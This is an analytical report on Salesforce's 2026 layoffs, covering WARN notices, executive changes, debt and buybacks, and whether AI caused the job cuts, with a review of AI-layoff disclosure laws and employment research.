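Employees described further job losses, some of which may not appear in the notices. Semjonova (2026), in *Salesforce Cuts Jobs Across Tableau, Trailhead, Community, and Events*, drew on LinkedIn posts by people who worked on events, community programmes for Salesforce's users, and Trailhead, the company's online training site. Other posts came from people in Marketing Cloud and Industries Cloud, which adapts Salesforce's software to particular industries. She noted that nobody had confirmed the final numbers.

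An anonymous source told Semjonova that the round had also eliminated half of Tableau's technical support team in North America, and that most of those people worked remotely. This would be the most striking cut of the round, but she cites only that source and does not give the size of the team. Her article is also inconsistent about remote staff. She first reports that the company did not disproportionately target them, then writes that the round mostly affected remote employees and people in community, content and events.

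Some of these employees are probably among the 133, since the Washington notice includes technical support and marketing jobs. Others may have worked from home in states where Salesforce cut too few jobs to require a notice. The round therefore included at least 133 layoffs if the company carried out all those it announced, and nobody outside Salesforce knows how many more there were.

The reported cuts in events and community work are hard to connect with AI agents. Semjonova writes that some Salesforce users had criticised the company's events for focusing too narrowly on Agentforce and neglecting the community. If Salesforce cared less about these activities, it would have needed fewer people to run them, regardless of what its agents could do. AI may have had more influence on training content, because language models can draft lessons, but the employees do not mention this in their accounts.

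### Third round or fourth?

Most reports call the August layoffs Salesforce's third round of 2026, including those by GeekWire, The Next Web and Chowdhury (2026, *Salesforce cuts jobs in Seattle and Bellevue as layoffs continue*). IBTimes UK does too, and also counts them as the fourth round in the Bay Area in less than a year. Semjonova calls them the fourth round of 2026 at the start of her article and the third at the end.

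Sources disagree on whether August was the third or fourth round of layoffs that year because it is unclear whether the 51 San Francisco layoffs Salesforce announced on 2 March were part of the February cut. San Francisco News' *Salesforce Will Lay Off 51 Employees In May 2026* (2026) describes the two separately. Hoodline (2026) called the June layoffs the third round of the year, which would make August the fourth. But Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Cuts More Roles Across Agentforce, Marketing Cloud, and MuleSoft* (2026) mentioned only the February cut before June, and Outlook Business also mentioned only one earlier round that year.

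| What is counted | Items | August is number |
|---|---|---|
| California notices in 2026 | March (51), June (86), August (74) | 3 |
| Rounds in 2026, with March as part of the February cut | February and March, June, August | 3 |
| Rounds in 2026, with March separate | February, March, June, August | 4 |
| California notices since September 2025 | September (262), March, June, August | 4 |

"Third" is the safer description because it is correct for California notices, which anyone can check. It is also correct for rounds if the March layoffs were part of the February cut. "Fourth in 2026" requires the March layoffs to have been a separate round, which no public evidence establishes. If IBTimes UK was counting California notices both times, its two figures are consistent. Hoodline observed that such mismatches are common when companies stagger layoffs or file notices on different schedules.

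More rounds of layoffs also do not mean that more people lost their jobs. Salesforce could have made the same cuts in one large round, and headlines would then have made the layoffs seem less persistent. The company made further cuts in November, after the August round.

### How large the cut was

The 133 jobs are about 0.16% of the 83,334 people Salesforce employed on 31 January 2026. The company does not publish how many employees leave voluntarily, but at an illustrative rate of 8% a year, about 128 would resign or retire each week, close to the number of jobs cut in August.

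The cuts were a larger share of Salesforce's staff in the affected areas than across the whole company. Salesforce had about 10,000 employees in San Francisco in 2024, so the 74 layoffs there were roughly 0.7% of its staff in the city. LinkedIn data from 2025 showed more than 3,000 employees in the Seattle area, so the 59 layoffs there were nearly 2%. Both staff counts are out of date, but the gap is wide enough that Salesforce probably cut a larger share of its staff in Washington. GeekWire asked the company for its current Seattle-area headcount, but its report includes no reply.

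Between September 2025 and August 2026, Salesforce gave notice of 473 layoffs in San Francisco and 152 in Washington, or roughly 5% of its staff in each place. That is a substantial reduction for local offices, though the company may have hired others there in the same period.

Cutting 133 jobs adds little to profit. If each person cost $300,000 a year in pay and benefits, a generous assumption, Salesforce would save about $40 million, or 0.1% of its yearly revenue. A general drive for higher margins therefore does not explain this round well on its own, unless the round was one of many such savings. Falling sales do not explain it either. The Next Web pointed out that revenue growth had picked up again after six quarters below 10%, and concluded that the company was reshaping itself more than shrinking.

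The round was also too small to be much of a test of Benioff's larger claim. Even if AI caused all 133 layoffs, they would equal a thirtieth of the 4,000 support job cuts he attributed to AI in 2025.

### What Benioff credited to AI

The coverage of the August notices quotes no one at Salesforce, including Benioff, giving AI as the reason for the cuts. GeekWire asked the company why it was making them, but its report does not include an answer. The articles link the cuts to AI through remarks Benioff had made on other occasions.

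IBTimes UK put "I Need Less Heads" in its headline, quoting a remark Benioff had made about customer support almost a year before. GeekWire noted that he was "touting efficiency gains" from AI in September 2025, when Salesforce laid off 93 people in Washington. Chowdhury made the same comparison. The Next Web was the most careful, writing that Benioff had spent the past year crediting AI with efficiency gains and that Salesforce had not explained whether these cuts came from automation or ordinary restructuring.

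The 2025 layoffs are a weak precedent for attributing the 2026 cuts to AI. Salesforce mentioned only rebalancing when it replied to GeekWire about the 93 jobs, even though Benioff was promoting AI in interviews that week. The 2025 layoffs, which reporters cited as background in 2026, therefore show only that layoffs and AI claims had coincided before.

When such background is repeated, it can end up being reported as the cause. In its article on the 51 layoffs of March, San Francisco News wrote that, according to Benioff, the company was laying people off because it was moving from human employees to AI ones. This resembles what he had said about support in August 2025, but he is not known to have said it about the job cuts of February or March. Someone who read only that article would reasonably conclude that Salesforce had announced layoffs due to AI.

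Salesforce published its quarterly results on 26 August, three weeks after the notices. In the results statement, Benioff praised the demand for the company's AI products and did not mention the layoffs. This is only weak evidence against an AI explanation, because chief executives seldom discuss small layoffs in a results statement. But it does make "Benioff credits AI" a misleading description of this round, even though it accurately describes his general view.

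Other employers also said little about their reasons. In the same week, Google announced 52 layoffs in Washington state, mostly of software engineers. Zillow, a property website, said it was cutting 7% of its workforce worldwide, including 91 jobs in Seattle, but did not say whether AI had played a part, according to KIRO 7. The Next Web wrote that the whole industry was reorganising around AI but rarely admitting it on the record. That may be right, but the lack of a stated reason is equally consistent with many other explanations.

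### New managers for engineering and support

Salesforce also changed its top management on the day it dated the notices. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing that US companies use to tell investors about important events, announced on 5 August that Srini Tallapragada, president and chief engineering and customer success officer, would step down the next day. He had therefore been in charge of writing software and looking after existing customers, two areas in which Benioff claimed large gains from AI.

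The Next Web reported that Tallapragada was leaving after 14 years, but he remained an employee as special adviser to Benioff, under an agreement that runs until 6 August 2027. He keeps his salary and bonus until the end of January 2027 and then earns $75,000 a year, while his existing share awards continue to vest. He can leave earlier on ten days' notice. Salesforce had evidently negotiated this before the announcement and must also have drawn up the list of layoffs in advance, so its managers were probably planning the two changes at about the same time.

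Two executives took over parts of his work. Rohan Kumar became chief platform and engineering officer. He had joined in June after 28 years at Microsoft and was based in Bellevue, GeekWire's *Tech Moves* reported. Miguel Milano, the chief revenue officer, became chief operating officer. According to Salesforce's *Miguel Milano*, he leads the company's "customer-facing growth engines" and is responsible for "accelerating customer success". Alexa Vignone, the chief sales officer, was to replace him as head of revenue, CNBC reported.

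Robin Washington was already chief operating and financial officer when Milano became chief operating officer. She kept her title, according to Martin in *Salesforce Promotes Long-Term Executive Miguel Milano to COO*, and Salesforce called her president and chief operating and financial officer in its results release of 2 December. Salesforce's *Miguel Milano, President & Chief Operating Officer* (2026), a media page last updated on 5 October, still lists him under his new title. Milano's part of the operating role appears to be sales and customers, which were largely his job before.

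That summer another Microsoft executive, Krishna Kumar Parthasarathy, who had worked on cybersecurity, announced that he was joining Salesforce as executive vice president of engineering. He was to run the engineering teams for Agentforce and for Service Cloud, the company's customer-support software, according to GeekWire. Salesforce was recruiting a senior engineering manager at about the time it was laying one off. It still needed such managers but evidently wanted different people, or wanted them in different places.

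Tableau's chief executive, Ryan Aytay, had recently left, as had Adam Evans, who ran Salesforce's AI business, and the chief trust officer, Brad Arkin. Salesforce's Rohan Kumar now lists Tableau among the products he leads, together with MuleSoft, Informatica, the core platform and security. When a company puts several acquired businesses under one manager, each often has its own product directors, support engineers and people who handle outages. The Washington notice includes these kinds of jobs. Salesforce has not said that it was merging such teams, but doing so would explain the list fairly well.

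But the company was staying in Seattle. It had recently renewed its lease on about 114,000 square feet in the Data 1 building in the Fremont district, which fits its statement that the offices would stay open. At 200 square feet per person, the space could hold about 570 people, nearly ten times the number it was laying off in the whole state. The lease is not evidence about AI, because the kinds of jobs in an office can change while its size stays the same.

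### Do the jobs point to AI or to reorganisation?

Benioff has made his strongest claims about AI in technical support and software engineering. Robin Washington said in May that engineers could ship twice as many features as a year earlier. If so, the company may need fewer of them on some products. AI tools are especially good at writing code, so engineers are among the workers one would expect automation to affect, even though The Next Web argued that cutting them complicates the idea of AI clearing out routine work.

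Layoffs are an odd response to a general rise in productivity. Salesforce had about 15,000 engineers. If 8% leave each year, it loses about 100 a month, and it could have cut 60 engineering jobs in less than three weeks by not replacing people who left, without paying severance or filing a notice. Salesforce said it had reduced much of its support team this way in 2025. A company that lays off particular employees has usually decided that it no longer wants certain positions, teams or people.

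AI could be the reason for that decision in a particular team. Resignations are scattered across a company, so they would do little to shrink one group if an AI agent took over most of its work in a few months. A large layoff in a single support team would fit this pattern, but cutting a few engineers and a director from different teams would not.

The senior jobs are the strongest evidence that the cuts were a reorganisation. Salesforce has not claimed that Agentforce can do the work of a vice president of sustainability or a senior vice president of software engineering. Such jobs more often disappear when a new executive removes a layer of management or the company ends a programme. AI might still have contributed indirectly if Salesforce was moving money from sustainability and events to Agentforce, but it would not be doing the work of the people who lost their jobs.

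On the public evidence, reorganisation is the better explanation for the cuts as a whole. It accounts for the senior titles, the mixture of departments and the timing without assuming that AI agents replaced anyone. But it explains the cuts to ordinary software engineers less well, because a change of managers does not by itself reduce the amount of code a company needs. Some of these engineers may have worked on products that Salesforce was merging or giving up, and others may have lost their jobs because colleagues with coding agents could cover their work.

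The job cuts most likely to have been caused by AI are those in Tableau's technical support team. If the anonymous employee is right that half of the North American team was cut, that share is close to the half of support conversations that Benioff said AI agents were handling in 2025. The match may be a coincidence, because his figure covered Salesforce's customers in general and he gave no separate one for Tableau. Salesforce would also have reason to shrink the team if it were combining Tableau's support with its own. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing whether AI agents or support engineers from elsewhere in the company now answer Tableau customers' questions.

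## Late August to December 2026: record revenue, new debt and another round of cuts

Salesforce earned record revenue in the quarter when it announced the August layoffs. But it had borrowed almost $29 billion earlier in the year, apparently in large part to buy back its own shares, and interest was costing it $467 million a quarter. In November it cut more jobs without disclosing how many.

### Growth with and without Informatica

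On 26 August Salesforce reported revenue of $11.3 billion for May to July, up 11% from a year earlier. Informatica, which Salesforce had not yet bought in mid-2025, contributed $456 million of the total. Without Informatica, revenue grew by 6.4%.

From August to October, revenue rose 13% to $11.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica's $470 million, the increase was about 8.8%. Salesforce also completed its purchase of Fin that quarter. It had expected Fin and Contentful, a content management company it was buying, to add $200 million by the end of January. Growth without these acquisitions was therefore probably closer to 8%.

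Without Informatica, growth would have stayed below 10% in both of these quarters, but the older business was clearly not shrinking.

The operating margin, counting all costs, was 20.5% in May to July, down from 22.8% a year earlier. In August to October it was 22.8%, up from 21.3% a year earlier. Salesforce lowered its forecast for all of fiscal 2027 from 20.6% in May to 20.0% in December, but kept its forecast for the adjusted margin, which excludes restructuring charges and share-based pay, at 34.3%. If Salesforce was saving money on staff, other costs offset the savings.

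General and administrative costs fell by 1% from May to July, even though acquiring Informatica must have added administrative staff. This fits Benioff's statement in May that Salesforce was not hiring more people in those departments. Research and development costs rose by 14%, although he had described the number of engineers as mostly flat.

The direct cost of subscriptions and support, which normally includes the pay of support staff, rose by 23%, or $376 million. Benioff had said AI was saving $100 million a year in customer service, or $25 million a quarter, which is too little to be visible next to that increase.

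The highlights of the two results statements contain many figures for AI sales and usage but none for headcount or labour saved. MarketBeat's summary of the December earnings call includes no remarks about layoffs. The closest remark in it is Robin Washington's comment that Salesforce's sales team was using the company's AI interfaces.

### Restructuring charges

Salesforce recorded $94 million in restructuring charges for May to July, compared with $4 million a year earlier. In December it forecast restructuring and acquisition-related costs of $0.48 per share for the full year, or about $400 million. It expected about $70 million of that to fall in November to January. Subtracting that and the $174 million already charged by the end of July leaves about $150 million for August to October. This is an upper limit on restructuring charges for the quarter, because it includes acquisition costs.

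| Quarter | Restructuring charge | Known job cuts |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2026 | $80 million | Fewer than 1,000 early in the year; 51 in the March notice, possibly part of the same cut |
| May to July 2026 | $94 million | 86 in San Francisco, others in Washington state and abroad |
| August to October 2026 | At most about $150 million | 133 in California and Washington, probably others |
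| November 2026 to January 2027 | At most about $70 million (forecast) | Number not disclosed |

The number of departures these sums would cover depends on the cost of each. Salesforce's 2023 plan implied about $175,000 per person, but the severance terms in Mint's *Salesforce layoff* suggest a lower figure. Employees under 60 get between 12 and 26 weeks of base pay. At an assumed salary of $180,000, that is $42,000 to $90,000, before health coverage and other costs.

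The $174 million charged from February to July would cover about 1,000 departures at $175,000 each, or about 1,900 at $90,000 each. Some of the money may have gone on offices, but the charges still suggest that far more people left than the 137 listed in the Californian notices of March and June.

### "This is not the SaaSpocalypse"

On the August earnings call, Benioff rejected the prediction that AI would destroy demand for subscription software. "This is not the SaaSpocalypse," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Lays Off Manager Whose Last Day Falls on Her 12th Work Anniversary*. "SaaSpocalypse" was traders' nickname for the slump in software shares.

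Revenue growth supported Benioff's argument. Salesforce was also persuading some customers to pay more for each seat, which would help its revenue if they needed fewer seats. By the end of October, premium licences had reached about 6% of all licences for its main sales and service products.

Contracted revenue that Salesforce had not yet recorded fell from $66.3 billion at the end of July to $65.3 billion at the end of October, AskTraders reported. The company's sales forecast for November to January was also slightly below analysts' expectations. The shares fell about 9% in after-hours trading on 2 December.

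Even before that drop, the stock had lost 27% in 2026 after losing 21% in 2025, according to The Business Times. Together, the two falls cut the share price by about 42%. Managers facing such a slump have reason to cut costs whether or not AI can do the work, because lower costs protect profits if sales weaken.

### Borrowing to buy back shares

In March 2026 Salesforce began a $25 billion accelerated share repurchase. In this kind of buyback, a company pays banks the full amount up front instead of buying its shares gradually on the market. The banks deliver most of the shares at once, usually by borrowing them from other investors, then spend several months buying shares on the market to return to the lenders. The average price over that period determines the total number of shares the company is owed, and the banks deliver the rest at the end.

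Salesforce received 103 million shares at the start of the buyback and had 133 million when the deal settled, between August and October. That was 14% of its shares, at an average price of about $188. Net income for August to October fell by 2.5% to $2.03 billion, but earnings per share rose by 13% because the buyback had spread the profit over fewer shares.

Debt evidently paid for most of the purchase. Salesforce's long-term debt rose from $10.4 billion at the end of January to $39.3 billion at the end of July, according to the quarterly filing reproduced by OpenCapital. Its interest costs rose to $467 million in August to October, from $67 million a year earlier. Salesforce no longer pays dividends on the 133 million shares, which saves about $59 million a quarter at the mid-2026 rate, compared with $400 million in extra interest.

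Interest uses up cash but doesn't affect the operating margin, because companies subtract it after calculating operating profit. Salesforce made the first half-yearly interest payment on its new debt in the August-to-October quarter, MarketBeat reported, and free cash flow for the quarter fell by a third to $1.5 billion.

Cutting staff costs would improve both margin and cash flow, so the debt strengthened Salesforce's existing motive to do so. But the company was not in financial trouble, as its operating income for the quarter was about $2.65 billion, more than five times its interest bill.

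### What 133 jobs save

The August cuts save about $40 million a year, assuming $300,000 per job. That is about 2% of Salesforce's annual interest, which comes to $1.87 billion at the latest quarter's rate. To cover the $1.6 billion a year in interest that the new borrowing added, Salesforce would have to cut about 5,300 jobs at the same saving per job, or 6% of its workforce.

Salesforce would save even less in the first year, about $13 million by the end of fiscal 2027, because the jobs ended on 5 October. Severance would cost between $6 million and $12 million at the assumed salary of $180,000. The adjusted margin still improves immediately because it excludes severance but includes the lower wage bill.

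The August cuts could have been part of a wider effort to save money, though it seems unlikely that anyone planned a round of this size to pay the interest. Companies often give each department a spending target, and managers may meet theirs by cutting a few positions each. The notices for San Francisco and Washington from September 2025 to August 2026 covered 625 jobs. If each job cost $300,000 a year, cutting them all would save about $188 million a year, a tenth of the interest bill. Salesforce has not published any such targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether they led to the August cuts.

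The debt can explain at most some of the cuts, because Salesforce had shrunk its support team by August 2025 and made its first cuts of 2026 before the buyback began. The margin targets are older and could have influenced all of these decisions.

As with the support team in 2025, a financial motive does not rule out a role for AI. Interest costs and margins are evidence of why Salesforce wanted fewer staff, but they don't show how it could manage with fewer.

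### Overlapping jobs after acquisitions

Salesforce announced more than ten acquisitions in 2026, according to The Business Times. They include Braze, a marketing tool, for $5.7 billion, and Cresta, an AI customer service platform. Each acquired company has its own finance, legal and personnel staff, and after a merger one department can often do the work of two. Layoffs for this reason are common and need not involve AI.

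*All the Layoffs in California in 2026* (2026), a list of official notices, includes one from Informatica for 35 jobs in Redwood City. Informatica gave the notice on 12 January, eight weeks after Salesforce completed its purchase of the company, and the jobs were to end on 28 February. The list doesn't give a reason, but the timing suggests that the cuts removed duplicate positions.

Informatica filed under its own name, so anyone counting Salesforce's notices would miss these jobs. It may have filed voluntarily, since the job cuts were below California's threshold of 50 and the notice came 47 days before the jobs ended rather than 60.

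Overlap with Informatica could explain some of the August cuts, especially since Salesforce had put Informatica, Tableau and MuleSoft under one executive. The later deals are much less likely causes, because Salesforce did not complete its purchase of Fin until September and in December still described Braze and Cresta as companies it had agreed to buy. Those two deals could lead to further cuts in 2027, because Salesforce already has its own marketing and customer service products.

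### The November cuts

On Monday 16 November, a senior manager in IT compliance and content strategy wrote on LinkedIn that Salesforce had eliminated her role and those of "several incredible teammates". She called it "yet another reduction in force initiative", according to NDTV's *My Last Day Is My 12th Workiversary*. Her post is the best evidence for the November round because she wrote about her own job under her own name.

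Much of the rest comes from Business Insider, which reviewed internal Slack messages in which employees discussed layoffs that week. One employee wrote that their manager had lost their job. Salesforce had not answered Silverman's request for comment when *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack* (2026) was published. Mint could not verify the layoffs independently. Salesforce has not disclosed how many people it cut or which teams and countries they worked in.

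The evidence for cuts in India is weaker. It comes from anonymous posts on Blind, a forum for employees, and Free Press Journal's *Salesforce Layoffs Reach India* notes that nobody has verified the details. One user who claimed to work for Salesforce there reported being on garden leave (still paid but no longer working) until 1 February 2027. Another mentioned packages of around 21 weeks' pay.

Salesforce's next annual headcount is for 31 January 2027. If the first post is accurate, that is one day before the leave ends, so the count could include people who stopped working in November.

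Salesforce's forecast of 2 December, made after the cuts, gives a rough idea of their size. The company expected at most about $70 million in restructuring and acquisition-related costs for November to January. If all of that went on severance, it would cover about 400 people at $175,000 each or 800 at $90,000. The actual number of cuts could be lower, because some of the money will go on acquisitions, or higher, if many of the jobs were in India or Salesforce had recorded part of the cost before November. A cut of several thousand people still seems unlikely.

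Silverman and Mint listed Salesforce's earlier cuts of the year, including 86 California jobs from the June notice that ended on 7 August, but left out the August round of 133 jobs, which ended on 5 October. With that round included, the November cuts were the fourth round of 2026, or the fifth if the March layoffs were separate.

Salesforce shares fell by 9.45% the day after the LinkedIn post. The layoffs are an unlikely cause, since they were small and lower costs, though Silverman's headline puts them and a cyberattack next to the fall. Both Silverman and Mint described continuing fears that AI would disrupt software companies, and Mint added that the Braze deal had raised questions about debt.

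None of these reports quotes Salesforce giving AI as the reason for the cuts. Business Insider also reported monthly limits on employees' AI spending. Salesforce denied having individual budgets across the business, and IBTimes UK found nothing linking the limits to the layoffs. The LinkedIn post gives little information about the cause either. AI can help draft compliance documents, but the manager did not say that it had replaced her team.

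No Salesforce WARN notice for the November cuts had come to light by early December. Layoff Desk's *4,993 workers in 50 layoff notices* (2026) collected notices dated 10 to 23 November from 41 states and Washington, DC. None of the ten largest, which each covered at least 126 workers, was from Salesforce, and the only new notice from Washington state was for a Seattle hotel. Money Tracker Daily's *California Layoffs November 2026* (2026) shows no Salesforce notice among those that California processed from 20 to 30 November. Mint's *LinkedIn, Cisco plan 252 layoffs in California*, which covers new Bay Area filings, names only LinkedIn and Cisco.

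A small Californian notice processed just before 20 November could be missing from these lists, and Salesforce could also have filed later. If its US employees, like the person in India, stayed on the payroll until 1 February, it had until 3 December to give 60 days' notice. If no notice appears, the round most likely cut fewer than 50 jobs at each Californian office and fewer than 50 in Washington state.

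## How far layoffs can be traced to AI: disclosure rules and employment research

Salesforce gave no reason for its August 2026 layoffs. Even if it had named AI, outsiders would have needed a way to check the claim. Attributing a job cut to AI means claiming that the employer would have kept the job if AI had not been available. Layoff notices and company accounts cannot record what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it through comparisons. Most other people rely on what employers choose to disclose.

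### What "because of AI" can mean

Suppose a support team shrinks from 100 people to 70 in the year after a company introduces AI agents. If falling demand would have reduced the team to 90 anyway, AI accounts for 20 of the 30 lost jobs. If managers had instead already decided to cut 30 jobs somewhere in the company, and chose support because the agents could cover the work, AI influenced which jobs disappeared but not how many. An executive could truthfully credit AI in both cases.

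AI can also lead to layoffs without doing any of the workers' tasks, if a company cuts staff to pay for AI or because investors fear AI will shrink its market. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, described the first case. He said in remarks quoted by CME Group (2026) that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles".

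Under the broadest definition, almost any Salesforce layoff in 2026 could count as AI-related, because the company was spending heavily on AI products and its shares had fallen partly on fears about AI. When Benioff spoke of needing "less heads", he meant more narrowly that AI agents were doing work people used to do.

### Why employers' explanations are unreliable

A company that sells AI has a reason to exaggerate how many jobs the technology replaces. Other companies may be tempted too, because investors would rather hear about new technology than about over-hiring or weak sales. A claim that AI caused layoffs is hard to disprove, since outsiders rarely know how a team divides its work between people and software.

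Companies also have reasons to play down AI's role in layoffs. Employees may be less willing to help introduce a tool if they expect it to replace them. Companies that admit to replacing people with AI risk their reputation, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, and they may attract politicians' attention. Lawsuits are another concern. National Law Review's advice on California's new disclosure rules suggests that employers make sure the reasons in their layoff notices match their internal records and public statements. This is harder when a chief executive talks about AI and staffing on podcasts.

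Which of these motives is stronger probably depends on the audience. Benioff credited AI when speaking to investors, customers and podcast hosts, while company spokespeople talked about rebalancing when reporters asked about particular layoffs. Neither account is neutral, so statements against the speaker's interest, such as Benioff's admission to analysts that agents had not "completely taken over" customer support, deserve more weight.

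### New York's checkbox

In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask employers announcing layoffs about automation, when its labor department added a question to the state's WARN form on whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the job losses. An employer that answers yes must specify whether the technology involved was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*.

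In the first year of New York's AI disclosure checkbox, more than 160 companies filed layoff notices and none ticked it, an agency spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg Law (*AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses*, 2026). The companies included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, both of which use AI in their operations. In December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no New York notice that cited AI.

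According to National Law Review, either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or employers were not reporting it. Underreporting is the more likely explanation for a result of exactly zero. Across the United States, employers publicly cited AI for about 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025. If 5% of the New York companies had cited it on the form, eight would have done so. The comparison is loose because the 5% is a share of jobs rather than companies, but the form asks only whether technology "contributed", so it should be easier for companies to answer yes.

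Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state makes clear what counts and whether employers must answer.

### New laws and bills

California's SB 951 requires more detail than New York's form. From 1 January 2027, a notice of a layoff caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation must carry the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement". The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide total every quarter. The July 2027 starting date that Giella gives is for a separate law on automated firing and discipline, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

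If Salesforce files another California notice in 2027 without the heading, it will in effect be stating that AI was not a substantial cause, which would be more informative than its silence in August 2026. But the law's text, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, does not define "substantial part", so the company would have some freedom to decide whether the heading applied.

The law also covers only layoffs, relocations and closures large enough to require a notice. Earlier drafts of the bill, posted on CalMatters, would have required employers to tell the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation. Lawmakers dropped that requirement and instead asked the department to report by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring. The report may include recommendations for such a rule.

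Salesforce says it shrank its support team partly by not replacing people who left, and that AI let it stop adding engineers. Because of this omission, SB 951 would not require a notice for either. The rule dropped from the bill might not have covered them anyway, because the bill came to cover only a permanent end to hiring, and Benioff described the engineering freeze one year at a time.

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill, the AI Labor Information Act, that would require businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones operating in the state, to report each year how many workers they had displaced or hired because of AI. They would also have to estimate how many positions they had left unfilled, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

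The New York bill would require Salesforce to report if it does business in the state, but the public might learn little about the company. Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026) says the state would publish only aggregate figures, such as totals by sector and business size. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by late August, when its sponsor and union leaders urged her to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Giella's December overview of state rules mentions only the WARN form for New York, which suggests that the bill had not become law by then.

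Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. It would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would compile them in a public report. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither bill had become law by early December, and unless Congress passes one before its term ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

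| Rule or bill | What employers report about AI | Does it cover jobs left unfilled? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York WARN form | Whether technology contributed to a layoff | No | In use since March 2025 |
| California SB 951 | Jobs, tasks and technology involved | No | Law; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut's AI law | Whether a layoff has a connection to AI or other technology | No | In force since October 2026 |
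| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of jobs lost and gained | Yes | Passed the legislature; apparently not signed |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs | A House sponsor says it covers "hiring shifts" | Pending in Congress |

All these measures depend on employers' own judgement of the cause. California has also announced a tracker that uses unemployment insurance claims, Mondaq reports. Claims avoid some of the problems of self-reporting, but they show who has lost a job, not why. They also miss people a company would have hired without AI.

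### The Challenger count

News reports usually take their national numbers for AI layoffs from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Each month the firm totals the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employers gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reported that employers cited AI for 20,992 of these cuts, more than 16 times the October figure. The table combines these numbers with Giella's totals for the year and the January-to-July figures from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The August-to-October row is Giella's totals minus the January-to-July and November figures.

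| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts for which employers cited AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts fell from 24% to 6% and then rose to 28% within a few months. AI did not become less capable in August and recover in November, so the swings must mostly reflect which large employers happened to announce cuts, since a few companies can change the total substantially. The yearly share is also higher partly because other cuts fell, especially in government, where announced cuts were 92% lower than in the same months of 2025. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12% instead of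 21%.

The consumer products company Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate made two of November's large announcements. Challenger said they had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" their cuts to AI, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). If his firm counted these cuts under AI, it had to judge that an allusion was enough. Procter & Gamble's plan also runs until 2030, so most of those jobs still existed when the announcement entered the statistics.

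An announced cut can be a closed vacancy or a withdrawn hiring plan rather than a layoff, and some announced cuts never happen, according to CME Group's description of the data. The count is therefore broader than WARN notices, which omit vacancies, but its total doesn't show how many people lost their jobs.

Other trackers get very different results. SkillSyncer had recorded 267 layoff events by 1 July 2026 and found that 56% explicitly cited AI or automation, according to National Law Review. It counted events rather than jobs, so a layoff of 50 people counted as much as one of 5,000.

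Even taken at face value, the Challenger numbers are small compared with the whole labour market. Employers attributed about 3,000 job cuts a week to AI in 2026. In the last week of November, 181,000 people filed first-time claims for unemployment benefits, the lowest number since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday had reduced it a little.

The method can undercount or overcount AI-related job cuts at Salesforce. The 133 August layoffs should not appear under AI, because the company gave no reason for them, even if agents had taken over some of the work. Someone applying the method to Benioff's podcast remarks could put all 4,000 support jobs under AI, although he never showed that agents accounted for the whole reduction.

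### What employment studies have found

Economists can compare occupations instead of relying on employers' explanations. They estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, which they call its "exposure", and then check whether employment has fallen more in highly exposed occupations.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is the best-known study of this kind. It uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. In the August 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The exposed occupations included software development and customer service, the two kinds of work about which Benioff has made his strongest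 claims.

More recent data show a similar gap. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, with data updated to early 2026) ranks occupations by how much their exposure to AI grew as models improved. Between the first half of 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew most and rose by 3% in the quarter where it grew least. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, the number fell by about 15% in the first group and rose by 2% in the second.

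These gaps could have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and many of the jobs they stopped filling were highly exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to rule this out by comparing occupations within the same company in the same month, so that a general hiring freeze would affect all of them. The gap remained in this comparison and also when they left out technology companies. Their method still can't rule out a change unrelated to AI that affected only exposed jobs, such as a company moving its support work abroad.

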